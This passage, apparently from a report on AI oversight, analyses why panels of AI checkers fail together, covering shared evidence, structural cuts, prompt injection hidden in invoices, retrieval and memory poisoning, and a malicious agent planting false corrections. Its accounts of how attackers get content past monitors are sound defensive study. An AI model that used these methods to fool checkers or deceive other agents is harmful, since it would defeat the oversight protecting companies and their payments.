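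The model is generous to redundancy. It assumes that, on any given invoice, one checker's miss has no effect on another's. If the invoice has difficulty θ, two checkers both miss it with probability θ². To get the joint miss rate, one averages θ² over all bad invoices, and a standard result in statistics gives

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The squared average is the independent estimate. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one invoice to another. It is never negative, so checkers chosen this way cannot, on average, fail together less often than the independent estimate.

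Suppose 95 per cent of bad invoices are easy, with a difficulty of 0.01, and 5 per cent are hard, with a difficulty of 0.5. The table shows what happens to 8,000 bad invoices as they go through three checkers.

| | Easy invoices | Hard invoices | Total | Total if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad invoices received | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Missed by the first checker | 76 | 200 | 276 | 276 |
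| Missed by the first two | 0.8 | 100 | 101 | 9.5 |
| Missed by all three | 0.01 | 50 | 50 | 0.3 |

Each checker alone misses 3.45 per cent of the time. Two checkers both miss 1.26 per cent of the time, which is the square of the average miss rate (0.12 per cent) plus the variance of the miss rate (1.14 per cent). All three miss together 0.63 per cent of the time, about 150 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

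The bad invoices that the first checker catches are mostly easy ones. Hard invoices make up only one in twenty of all bad invoices, but nearly three in four of those that get past the first checker. The second checker therefore misses 37 per cent of the bad invoices that reach it, compared with 3.45 per cent of bad invoices overall. Phi for the pair is 0.34, even though the two checkers share no code and never communicate.

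Another measure, from Yang, is the number of independent checkers that would give the same joint miss rate. This number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the individual miss rate (or of the geometric mean of the individual rates, if they differ). The three checkers in the table are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Eckhardt and Lee proved that programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur in practice. A low failure rate doesn't guarantee independence. In one of their examples, programs fail on average 0.02 per cent of the time and decide by majority. A designer who assumed independence would expect five programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen.

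The model is more useful for explaining shared failures than for predicting them. Littlewood and colleagues note that measuring one input's difficulty would take many separately built programs, and a real project has two or three. The formula also gives an average over pairs of programs, so a particular pair might have no failures in common.

Eckhardt and Lee's programs always give the same answer to the same input, but a language model's verdict can vary from run to run. Littlewood describes a hardware model with the same mathematics, in which a pump may start today and fail tomorrow under the same conditions. If a company asks one checker about each invoice three times, an invoice's difficulty becomes that checker's own chance of missing it on a single run. Repetition helps catch invoices that the checker misses occasionally, but not those it misses every time.

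### Checkers with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies when all the programs come from the same pool, so that an input has one difficulty for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different methods, such as different programming languages or testing routines. An input then has one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and

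joint miss rate = A's average × B's average + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, A and B fail together less often than independent checkers with the same failure rates would.

Suppose that checker A often overlooks wrong totals and checker B often overlooks changed account numbers. Each type of error makes up 5 per cent of bad invoices and has a difficulty of 0.5 for the checker that is weak on it. All other difficulties are 0.01. Each checker still misses 3.45 per cent of bad invoices on its own, but only 0.06 per cent get past both, half the 0.12 per cent expected if they failed independently. That is fewer than five out of 8,000 bad invoices, compared with 101 when the two checkers have the same weak points.

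Choosing different methods doesn't guarantee a negative covariance. Ghanem argues that AI systems from different companies may share blind spots because they learned from overlapping data, so a model that checks code may overlook the very flaws that another model tends to write. To test for this, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the other model's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If a checker misses 30 per cent of the former and 10 per cent of the latter, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a lower ratio means that the pair fails together less often than independent models would.

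### When an attacker picks the input

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the covariance formula to two programs that watch a network for intruders, and note that attackers control the mixture of attacks. In the example with easy and hard invoices, a thief who knows which are hard will send only those. The easy 95 per cent then drops out of the calculation, and the joint miss rate for three checkers is

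0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 per cent.

That is 20 times the average rate and about 3,000 times the estimate that assumes the checkers fail independently. The thief has raised the chance that all the checkers fail from the average of θ³ over all bad invoices to its highest value.

Even this figure understates the risk, because it is the chance that one hard invoice succeeds when the thief cannot test it first. If the thief can send 20 hard invoices with different wording, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 93 per cent. Difficulty can also be higher than 0.5. If an injected paragraph fools almost every available model, its difficulty is close to 1, and three checkers protect the company little better than one.

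Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies even to deliberate attacks, because the defender is uncertain about what attackers will do and when. They are replying to some security specialists who object that such attacks aren't random. They concede that the probabilities can be hard to obtain, especially for a one-off attack by a hostile government.

They advise measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack, because an overall average becomes useless when the mix of attacks changes. Separate rates also limit the joint miss rate, since two checkers cannot both miss more cases of a given type than the better one misses alone. If one checker misses 40 per cent of invoices with injected text and the other misses 3 per cent, at most 3 per cent get past both, however correlated their misses are. But the 3 per cent is an average over the injected texts in the test, and an attacker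 can search for the wording that works best. Yang similarly warns against using average results to judge protection against an attacker who adapts.

Different weak points still help against a thief who chooses the worst type of invoice. The table compares the panels from the earlier examples.

| Panel | Joint miss rate if errors were independent | Average over all bad invoices | Worst type of invoice |
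|---|---|---|---|
| Three checkers with the same weak points | 0.004% | 0.63% | 12.5% |
| Two checkers with the same weak points | 0.12% | 1.26% | 25% |
| Two checkers with different weak points | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.5% |

Two checkers with different weak points do better than three that share the same ones, both on average and in the worst case. This holds only if no type of invoice is hard for both checkers. A common-mode input is hard for both, and a thief has a strong incentive to look for one.

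Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer of defence to be strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. A checker that catches what the strongest one misses can therefore be a better second checker than one with a higher individual score.

### Majority, unanimity and false alarms

So far, a rejection by any one checker has been enough to block an invoice. To compare this rule with the others, suppose that good invoices vary as bad ones do. Of the good invoices, 95 per cent look ordinary, and each checker wrongly rejects 1 per cent of these. The other 5 per cent look odd, and each checker wrongly rejects half of them.

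| Rule for approving a payment | Bad payments that pass | Good payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 3.45% | 3.45% |
| All three approve | 0.63% | 7.2% |
| At least two approve | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| One approval is enough | 7.2% | 0.63% |

A majority vote of three checkers is only a little better than a single checker, because about half the hard invoices here get past either one. If the checkers' errors were independent, the vote would let through 0.35 per cent of bad payments.

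Unanimity stops more fraud than majority rule but also blocks more good payments, and the rarer fraud is, the more good payments it blocks for each extra fraud it stops. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. Under majority rule, between two and three of them pass, and the panel blocks about 2,500 good payments. Under unanimity, fewer than one passes on average, but the panel blocks about 7,200 good ones. Each additional fraud stopped therefore adds roughly 2,450 false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the payments are large and staff can clear a false alarm in a minute, but probably not if every blocked payment delays a supplier by a week.

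The choice between a majority vote and a veto matters more when a thief selects the invoices. Eckhardt and Lee showed that if an input's difficulty exceeds 0.5, adding voters makes a majority more likely to be wrong. On an invoice with a difficulty of 0.6, one checker errs 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three 65 per cent and a majority of five 68 per cent. The error rate approaches 100 per cent as the panel grows. If any one checker can block a payment, the same invoice passes three checkers 22 per cent of the time and five checkers 8 per cent, although going from three to five raises the share of good payments blocked from 7.2 to 9.5 per cent. A majority vote is therefore worse than a single checker against a thief who can find such invoices, but a veto still helps as long as the checkers sometimes disagree.

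## The routes by which one input reaches every checker

The three invoice checkers run on different companies' models, but they share most of the software that prepares each payment for review. An invoice arrives as a PDF attached to an email, and a program called a parser converts it to plain text. The agent reads the text, calls a tool to look up the supplier, and drafts a payment. Another program then fills in a prompt template for each checker with the invoice text, the tool's output, a transcript of the agent's work and the draft. Each checker returns a verdict, and the program counts the approvals. An error at any step before the verdicts can reach all three checkers.

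### The document

Everything the supplier put in the file, including the pale paragraph, reaches the checkers by this route, and each one sees the same words. A checker avoids this route only if it receives neither the file nor anything copied from it. A checker that compares the draft's account number with the supplier register meets this condition if the draft has only fixed fields, such as an amount and an account number. If the draft also has a free-text payment reference, the agent may copy a sentence from the invoice into it and so pass the injected text to the checker.

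Some designs require this sharing. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a voting protocol that gives every checker the same package of evidence and counts approvals together only if they refer to the same package. This rule stops anyone from combining approvals of different versions of a request, but it also guarantees that a false statement in the package reaches every checker. A protocol could instead require that all votes concern the same payment and let the evidence differ.

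### The parser and the prompt template

The parser determines how much of the file any checker can see. If it keeps the words but drops their colour, text that a person would overlook because of its colour reaches all three checkers as an ordinary paragraph. A parser can also lose text. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about company filings. The system's first parser looked for the risk section in a filing by the chipmaker NVIDIA, found the heading in the table of contents, and returned 40 characters instead of the full section of more than 114,000. Adding more checkers would not have helped, because they would all have received the same 40 characters.

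The template supplies the instructions around the evidence. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a panel in which all checkers get the same template, apart from a passage on their role, such as security auditor, and a description of the records they may read. A badly worded rule in the common part would affect every role. Zheng and colleagues found such a fault in a pilot, where their prompts led two different models to treat any change of version number as a reason to reject. They added a line saying that a version difference alone was not enough.

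Using two parsers, or having separate people write the instructions, removes these routes. The document route remains, because two parsers that work correctly will both deliver the pale paragraph.

### Tool outputs

The supplier lookup returns a record, and the software pastes it into every prompt. If the record is wrong, the checkers receive an invoice, a draft and a record that all agree.

In a live trial, FinVeriQA was asked how NVIDIA's revenue had changed. It gave figures for a rival, AMD, because one of its agents was still reading a sample file. A validation program then compared every number in the answer with the system's notes. The notes came from the same file, so the numbers matched and the answer passed. The system failed in the same way on a question about Alphabet.

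In a controlled test, Rajpurohit and colleagues then altered one figure in each of 60 passages from filings and had a small model, Mistral-7B, answer questions from them. Checking the answers against the altered passages flagged 35 per cent of the resulting errors, compared with 77 per cent when checking against the originals. With a small reasoning model and 40 passages, the rates were 68 and 90 per cent. The check against the originals always had the true passage, so its results are an upper limit on what a separate source would achieve in practice.

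Disagreement between tools can be a warning. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested language models that judged network traffic from the outputs of several detectors. When one or two detectors were corrupted, the models declined to give a verdict more often than they accepted the false label. When three were corrupted, the models accepted the false label for about half of the affected traffic, and their accuracy fell to 13 per cent or less.

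Giving each checker its own tool may not stop one input from reaching them all. Zheng and colleagues point out that two tools can draw on the same database copy, cache or extraction job, and the same goes for shared search indexes and memories. In their tests, two different models both approved 81.7 per cent of unsafe actions when they read from the same stale source, and 7.3 per cent when one read an independent copy. When every source was stale, the pair with separate sources still approved 41.4 per cent. The tools therefore need data from different origins that do not fail together.

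### The transcript

The transcript records the agent's actions and its explanations for its decisions. If the agent believed the pale paragraph, it may write in its explanation that the finance department confirmed the new account. The claim then looks like the agent's own finding and can mislead a checker that has never seen the invoice. If the checkers work in sequence, the transcript may also include the verdicts of earlier checkers.

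Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested how one shared message affects a panel of six open models. The models classified texts as safe or harmful, and a text counted as harmful if at least four of them classified it that way. Before the vote, each model received a message in which six invented colleagues gave the wrong answer. Compared with a condition in which the colleagues abstained, the wrong answers raised the panel's false-alarm rate on safe texts from 43 to 100 per cent.

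The message did much less to get harmful texts through. The average model's misses rose from 8.2 to 22.1 per cent, but the panel's rose only from 6.3 to 7.7 per cent, because a majority still voted correctly. In a separate comparison, pushes towards "unsafe" changed the models' verdicts about 75 per cent of the time, and pushes towards "safe" did so 17 per cent of the time. On this evidence, a thief would find it easier to make a panel block good payments than approve a bad one. But most of the models were small and several were from 2024, and the message only asserted a verdict, whereas a false claim that the finance department has checked an account gives a model a reason to approve.

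Hu and Qu also found that the 100 per cent figure can be explained without a hidden link between the models' errors. The message raised the average model's false alarms from 56.5 to 87.5 per cent, and at the new rates even independent errors would produce a wrong majority almost every time. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the message made the safe texts very difficult.

The software can block this route by showing at least one checker only the proposed action and the original records, without the agent's explanation or the other checkers' verdicts. However, that checker may not be able to tell whether the user asked for the payment.

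### Counting the faults that could approve an action

When several routes lead to several checkers, it is hard to see how exposed the panel is. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu reduce the question to a count.

A fault root is an event that the analyst has listed as a possible starting point for errors, such as a stale data feed, a poisoned document or a bug in the program that splits text into tokens. The exposure of a root is the set of checkers that the fault can reach, directly or through intermediate steps. An exposed checker may still judge correctly. The structural cut is the smallest number of roots whose combined exposure includes enough checkers to approve an action. If *m* approvals are needed,

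cut = the smallest number of roots that together reach at least *m* checkers.

He and Yu also give each checker its own root, which represents a private mistake that reaches no other checker. The cut can therefore never exceed *m*, because *m* private mistakes always suffice.

In the earlier case, three of five checkers must approve. Checkers 1, 2 and 3 read the same stale data feed, while 4 and 5 have separate sources. The feed's exposure is {1, 2, 3}, so the cut is 1. Moving checker 3 to a separate source leaves only two checkers on the feed, so a second fault is needed and the cut is 2. If all five have separate sources, the cut is 3. Keeping the original sources but requiring four approvals instead of three would also raise the cut from 1 to 2.

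The table applies the count to the invoice panel. It treats the draft payment as the item being judged, not as a root, and assumes the draft has no free-text field.

| What the three checkers read | Cut if two must approve | Cut if all three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| All read the invoice | 1 | 1 |
| Two read the invoice, one reads the supplier register | 1 | 2 |
| One reads the invoice, one the register, one the record of past payments | 2 | 3 |
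| As in the row above, but the register and the payment record come from one database | 1 | 2 |

Having one of the three checkers read the register instead of the invoice helps if approval must be unanimous, but not if a majority is enough, because the two that still read the invoice can approve the payment without the third.

He and Yu prove that finding the exact cut is computationally hard in general for large panels with many overlapping roots. A quick lower bound is often enough. If *m* approvals are needed and no root reaches more than *r* checkers, the cut is at least *m* divided by *r*, rounded up. For example, if five approvals are needed and no root reaches more than two checkers, at least three faults are necessary.

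Any unsafe approval also requires at least as many faults as the cut, provided that approving an unsafe action counts as an error, every such error traces back to a listed root, and the exposure map omits no path. If the cut is then 2, no single listed fault can get an unsafe action approved. A cut of 1 means that a single fault could be enough, though the exposed checkers may notice it.

He and Yu propose a controller that enforces a minimum cut. After the checkers vote to approve an action, the controller reconstructs from logs what each checker actually read, treats any unknown dependency as shared, and refuses the action if the cut is too low.

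### Why extra voters cannot repair a low cut

A panel of any size can have a cut of 1. If a million checkers all read one document, that document's exposure is the whole panel, which includes every group large enough to approve. One root is therefore sufficient, even if the rule requires a million approvals. Zero roots are not sufficient, because then no checker is exposed, and an empty group cannot approve anything.

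The other proof shows that adding checkers cannot raise the cut if the number of approvals required stays the same and the original checkers' inputs don't change. Suppose the original panel has a cut of 2, so some pair of roots reaches enough checkers to approve. After ten checkers are added, that pair still reaches the same checkers, and their approvals are still enough. Faults in those two roots can therefore do the same damage, so the cut cannot be higher than 2. The same argument works for any starting number.

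Adding a checker can even lower the cut. If three of five checkers must approve and the most widely read source reaches two of them, the cut is 2. If a sixth checker reads the same source and three approvals are still enough, that source reaches three checkers and the cut falls to 1, so a single fault can authorise the action.

The proof doesn't apply if the threshold rises with the panel. If three checkers use the shared feed and the rest use separate sources, going from three of five approvals to five of seven raises the cut from 1 to 3, because passing a bad action would take two private mistakes as well as the stale feed. However, five checkers would also have to approve every legitimate action.

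### A simulation with programmed failures

He and Yu simulated four panels of three checkers and recorded how often each approved an unsafe action when one evidence source was faulty.

| Panel | Unsafe approvals, two of three needed | Unsafe approvals, all three needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
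| Three models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Separate evidence also made the faults more visible. Under the two-of-three rule, the share of cases in which the checkers disagreed rose from about 26 to 91 per cent when a single model had separate sources.

These numbers do not measure language models. No model read any evidence: the "checkers" were random draws with failure probabilities that He and Yu had chosen. For a stale observation, for example, they set the chance that an exposed checker fails at 94 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of three fail is then

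3 × 0.94² × 0.06 + 0.94³ = 0.9896, or about 99 per cent.

With a chosen probability of 30 per cent, the same formula would give 21.6 per cent. The tiny gap between one model and three also comes from the settings. He and Yu present the simulation as a check that their program reproduces the theory, which it does.

Two experiments with real models suggest that changing the model can matter more than the simulation implies. Zheng and colleagues made nearly the same comparison as the simulation when they tested pairs of checkers. Two runs of one model on shared evidence let through 74.2 per cent of unsafe actions, compared with the 62.9 per cent already reported for two different models. When the second run of one model used a separate source, the pair let through 33.3 per cent. Changing the source therefore helped much more than changing the model, but both helped.

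The other experiment tested He and Yu's earlier panel, in which checkers with mixed models and roles approved 0.3 per cent of unsafe infrastructure changes. A panel of copies of one compact model approved 21 per cent. The compact model's weakness may explain part of that gap. More importantly, the researchers labelled each change safe or unsafe on the assumption that the supplied evidence was true. Mixed models may well be better at spotting a dangerous change when the records are accurate, but the experiment provides little evidence of how they perform when the records are false.

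### The benchmark that could test it

To test real models, He and Yu prepared a benchmark of 120 tasks, 80 with an unsafe proposal and 40 with a safe one. Each task has three packages of evidence, and any one of them, if accurate, is enough for a correct decision. In one task, an agent proposes to delete a copy of an orders database that is still handling three queries. The first package contains a faulty metric showing no queries, the second shows network connections from active clients, and the third shows open transactions. In a panel with shared evidence, every checker gets only the faulty metric, while in a panel with separate evidence, each checker gets a different package.

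He and Yu left running the benchmark to others, and nobody appears to have published results by early December 2026. Full results would still leave two gaps. The benchmark corrupts only the first package, so it assumes that the sources are separate and tests whether models use that separation. The faults it introduces are mostly stale or missing data, with some fabricated details such as a false incident number. None of the listed fault types is an instruction addressed to the checker, so the results would not show how often injected text can sway a panel.

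### Roots that nobody listed

The cut counts only the roots on the analyst's list. If two checkers must both approve and each queries a different service, the cut is 2. If someone then discovers that both services read the same database, the cut drops to 1, although the system hasn't changed. He and Yu prove that adding roots or newly found connections can lower the cut but never raise it, so a high cut may be due to missed roots or connections rather than a thorough design.

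No one can tell from the checkers' verdicts alone whether the checkers reached them independently. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two reports that agree on a question with even odds, where each report is correct 70 per cent of the time. If the reports are independent, the chance that they are right is 84.5 per cent. If one is a copy of the other, it is still 70 per cent. Both cases look identical to someone who has only the reports, so no method of combining them can give the correct probability in both.

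Bara also tested this with a small language model that estimated companies' revenue from invented memos. When a formula treated each estimate as independent, its 95 per cent ranges contained the true figure 94 per cent of the time with one estimate, but only 26 per cent with 32 estimates from the same memo. Comparing the reports' wording could not replace knowing their origin, because a program that grouped similar reports to detect duplicates reacted strongly to changes in style and hardly at all to a fourfold change in the number of sources.

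Records of where each checker's evidence came from are therefore necessary, but Bara notes that they cannot prove independence either. Two documents with no recorded source in common may both rely on a third document that nobody recorded, and someone who wants to appear independent can falsify the record.

A weakness shared by all the models is also a root. He and Yu left it out when calculating the cuts for their four panels, and they acknowledge that including it would expose the panel with one model and separate evidence. Different models can share a weakness too. If all three models in the invoice panel tend to overlook two swapped digits in a long account number, the cut is 1 even when each reads a separate source. For prompt injection, a cut of 1 is too low, because the weakness does no harm until hostile text reaches the model, and a checker that sees only account numbers receives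 no such text.

Separate sources also cannot protect against a change that happens after every checker has read its evidence. In 36 runs of a test on a live database, Zheng and colleagues had another program alter the data between the last check and the action. Every design that relied on checkers alone carried out the same 12 unsafe actions, whether or not the sources were separate. When the database tested all the safety conditions in the same step as the action, it allowed no unsafe actions in 216 runs. For the invoice company, the equivalent would be a payment system that compares the account number with the register at the moment it sends the money.

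## Shared search indexes, memories and summaries

Checkers that look up their own evidence, rather than reading only what the software gives them, can still all receive the same false page, because they often search the same index, a stored collection of passages. Checkers can also share a memory of past work, or depend on one model's summary of a source that none of them has read.

### How a search chooses passages

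A retrieval pipeline is the search system that selects passages and puts them in a model's context. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, describe what happens when a question arrives. The system turns the question into a vector too, and compares it with the vector of every passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

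similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|),

where q is the question's vector and p the passage's. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they have little in common. The system ranks the passages by this score and inserts the top few, often ten or twenty, into the model's prompt beside the question. The model then writes its answer. This method is known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

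The search system scores each passage by how closely it matches the question, not by whether it is true. Two checkers that ask the same thing in different words produce similar vectors, so they get mostly the same passages. Building the checkers on different models doesn't change this, because the shared search system does the ranking.

The same thing happens on the open web. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three agent systems that run many searches and then write a report. Pages that the public can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17 to 23 per cent of the addresses the systems retrieved, and some came up repeatedly. One system found the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

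### A planted page that passes two checks

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant which bank account to use for a supplier, Harrow Paper. The company's search index holds its emails, invoices and internal notes. A thief has emailed the company a notice that Harrow's account is now 30417 and that the old one, 88206, has closed. The indexing program stored the notice automatically.

The answering model searches for "Harrow Paper bank account" and proposes 30417. The first fact-checker searches for "Is 30417 Harrow Paper's account?" and the second for "Harrow Paper payment details". Each search returns the two passages with the highest scores. The scores in the table are invented.

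| Passage | Answering model's search | First checker's search | Second checker's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted notice (30417) | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| January invoice (88206) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Payment terms | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Delivery schedule | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

All three models receive the planted notice and the January invoice. The invoice shows the true account number, but the notice explains the difference, so both checkers may well approve the answer. The notice scores highest for the first checker because that checker's search contains the number the thief supplied. A fact-checker that searches for the claim it is checking can therefore be more likely than the answering model to find the page the claim came from.

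This system has a structural cut of 1, since one planted page can mislead every checker. Ordinary quality tests may not reveal the problem. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) points out that a system scores well on current measures if it answers faithfully from a poisoned document. If the January invoice were missing from the index, the checkers would have no evidence against the notice. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that use retrieval, notes that checking a claim by retrieval cannot correct it when the truth is not in the collection.

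### What poisoning experiments have found

Corpus poisoning means planting text in a collection so that a search will retrieve it and a model will base its answer on it. PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack that researchers often take as their starting point, planted five passages for each question it targeted. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) reports that GPT-4 then gave the attacker's chosen answer 90 to 99 per cent of the time. Later attacks need less material. *ToxicRAG* (2026) and *DenialRAG* (2026) both study poisoning with a single document.

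Zhang and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which the attacker can only add a comment to an existing public page. They altered search results inside a test system rather than on the live web. As few as 13 added words on one page reached the agents in 57 to 76 per cent of runs. When the words did reach an agent, its report mentioned the attacker's product or business 38 to 51 per cent of the time. The attacker didn't need to know the user's question or the agent's searches. Blocking all such pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

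*Fact2Fiction* (2025) shows that the explanations fact-checking systems give for their verdicts can help an attacker decide what false evidence to plant. Qazi and colleagues planted false sentences in the collection that supplied a checker's training evidence. In the worst case, these sentences made up 7.4 per cent of the collection but took 35 per cent of the places in the search results. The checker's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.28 to 0.15 on a test with six grades of truthfulness. The searches during the test were clean, so the damage was in the checker itself. Other checkers trained on the same evidence could acquire the same hidden fault.

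None of these experiments had an answering model and separate fact-checkers search the same poisoned index, and nobody appears to have published such a test as of early December 2026. The overlap that Zhang and colleagues found suggests that the checkers would often see the planted page, but it doesn't show how often they would believe it.

Changing the search method may help. *RAGuard* (2026) reports that poisoned passages making up 5 to 20 per cent of the collection had no success against keyword search. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and these passages changed the meaning of the originals while keeping most of their words. But the attack targeted embedding search, and an attacker who expected keyword search could write the passages differently.

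### False records and hidden instructions

The Harrow notice contains a false statement but no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would pass it. Another planted page might contain only true facts and a sentence telling any AI reader to approve the payment. A program that compares account numbers with a trusted list would pass that page.

Developers often design a defence for one of these threats. Tan and colleagues designed theirs mainly for false text, not for prompt injection. A model that resists one threat can also be vulnerable to the other. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, hid forged records among files that AI agents had to search. The agents resisted explicit instructions in every setting tested, but some of the forged records fooled them. A forged record contains no command, so training a model to ignore commands in documents does little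 to make it doubt the record.

Filters that look for strange text also miss some attacks. Some early attacks produced gibberish that scored well in a search, and defenders learned to detect it. Qazi and colleagues instead had a language model write fluent false sentences. RAGDefender, an existing filter, reportedly detected 94 per cent of earlier attacks but caught only 27 to 38 per cent of these. The team's own filter, which looks for passages that fit poorly with the rest of the search results, caught 70 to 86 per cent.

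### Several pages, one source

A checker may look for a second page that confirms the first. Suppose an employee reads the Harrow notice, updates the supplier's page on the internal site and mentions the change in meeting minutes. A search now finds three documents with the number 30417. They have different authors and wording, but all depend on the thief's email. This is false corroboration, in which several pages seem to confirm a claim but repeat a single source.

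Near-copies are common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English-language articles and found that 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of these were agency stories, licensed articles or material shared between papers with the same owner.

Metales and colleagues then gave four AI judges 80 false claims about invented people, so that the judges could not already know the answers. The table shows the percentage of claims that each judge accepted as true.

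| Judge | One report | Three copies from three outlets | Three copies from one outlet | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 0 | 74 |
| Phi-4 | 21 | 90 | 62 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 0 |

The two smaller models, Llama and Phi-4, treated reprints in different outlets as confirmation, and a note that the copies shared a source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually accepted a single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim or gave no verdict when given the note. But it accepted all the claims when the three reports used different wording, and 36 per cent when a note described them as rewrites of one story. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test was also hard by design, since the models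 had almost no evidence except the reports.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026), which borrows its method from the study of Islamic tradition, proposes that a second report should add credit to a claim only if the two reports' chains of sources have no link in common. This rule requires knowing the chains, which Metales and colleagues estimated by grouping reports that looked like copies and showing the judge one from each group. In a test with real articles and inserted claims, grouping cut the share of lies that Phi-4 accepted from about 60 per cent to 9 per cent when the reports were plain copies. When the copies were rewritten with invented details, Phi-4 still accepted 34 per cent.

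Comparing wording alone caught none of the 600 rewrites by three language models, so the researchers added a test for names that were missing from the earlier report. This worked well on the machine rewrites but recognised only 17 per cent of naturally written articles that drew on the same source. Neither test can expose outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other.

### A shared memory of past success

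Some teams of agents keep records of tasks they solved and retrieve those records when they work on similar tasks. A false statement in one of these records can reach the whole team, and it seems more credible because the record comes from a task that was solved.

In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) tested this with three agents that discussed each question for two rounds and then decided by majority vote. The system retrieved records of past successes and showed the same ones to all three agents. One agent was malicious. During earlier tasks, it helped the team reach the right answer but added a false "correction" that applied only to a particular future question. Because the team had succeeded, the system stored the whole discussion, including the correction.

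The table shows the percentage of questions on which the team switched to the attacker's chosen wrong answer, counting only questions it answered correctly without an attack.

| Attack | Reasoning questions | Common misconceptions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious agent states the correction in the discussion | 3.6 | 18.1 | 11.9 |
| Correction is in memory, malicious agent absent | 22.9 | 60.2 | 49.3 |
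| Correction is in memory, malicious agent points to it | 32.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |

When the malicious agent merely stated the correction, the others usually rejected it. They gave the same content much more weight when it came from the team's own record. In one medical case, the question was which drug to avoid in a patient with heart disease. An honest agent acknowledged that the right answer, methylergometrine, was a problem for such patients, but then followed an instruction in the record and chose oxytocin. Ahn and Chang found the same pattern in examples from the other two sets of questions.

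Voting gave little protection because the honest agents had read the same record. In a further test with the model Gemma, the honest agents gave the wrong answer an average probability of 61 per cent in the first round, before they saw any message from the malicious agent. The attack was less successful on reasoning questions, where an agent can work out the answer for itself.

The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the future question and had up to three chances to plant the correction. All the agents in a team also ran on the same model, a small one in the main tests. A more selective memory system roughly halved the attack's success rate on misconceptions and medical questions. An AI auditor that reviewed the discussions reduced the success rate on medical questions only from 79.1 to 67.2 per cent, possibly because specialist claims are hard to check from a transcript.

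Labelling records by origin also has limits. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), another study of poisoned memory, notes that a label such as "untrusted" describes how a record arrived, not whether it is false. A system that discards everything with that label also loses useful, legitimate records that arrived through the same channel.

### A weak reader's summary

Companies often save money by having a cheap model read the files and report to an expensive one. If several strong checkers receive the same report, any mistake in it becomes a common-mode input to all of them.

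Wang and Mannby tested a two-model arrangement in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They asked questions about a fictional story and hid forged documents in a store of 35 files that also held the genuine record. The forgeries had two flaws: they predated the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. When Claude Opus 5 searched the files itself, it gave the forged answer on 1 of 180 questions. When the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for it, Opus 5 gave the forged answer on 75. It made no such errors when a second copy of Opus 5 did the searching, so delegation alone did not cause the failure.

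The summary often left out the warning signs. Opus 5 noticed the missing reference line every time it opened a forged file, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases. Opus 5 still gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96. Strong models also do not always catch a forgery when they read the source themselves. When Wang and Mannby removed both flaws from another type of forgery, Opus 5 accepted it on 175 of 180 questions with no weaker model involved.

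In a separate simulation, they gave a misled worker's report to five strong models from three companies. The models repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases, so replacing one with another made almost no difference. When the models also received the source record, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were still wrong. In a smaller test with a real coding product, a verifier told only that the files might be unreliable reduced the errors from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40. Another verifier, which required a quotation from the original record, reduced them to 3 in 40, but the difference between the two verifiers could easily be due to chance.

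The company with three invoice checkers should attach the invoice to any summary of it. This gives the checkers the details the summary left out, but it also exposes them to any injected text in the invoice.

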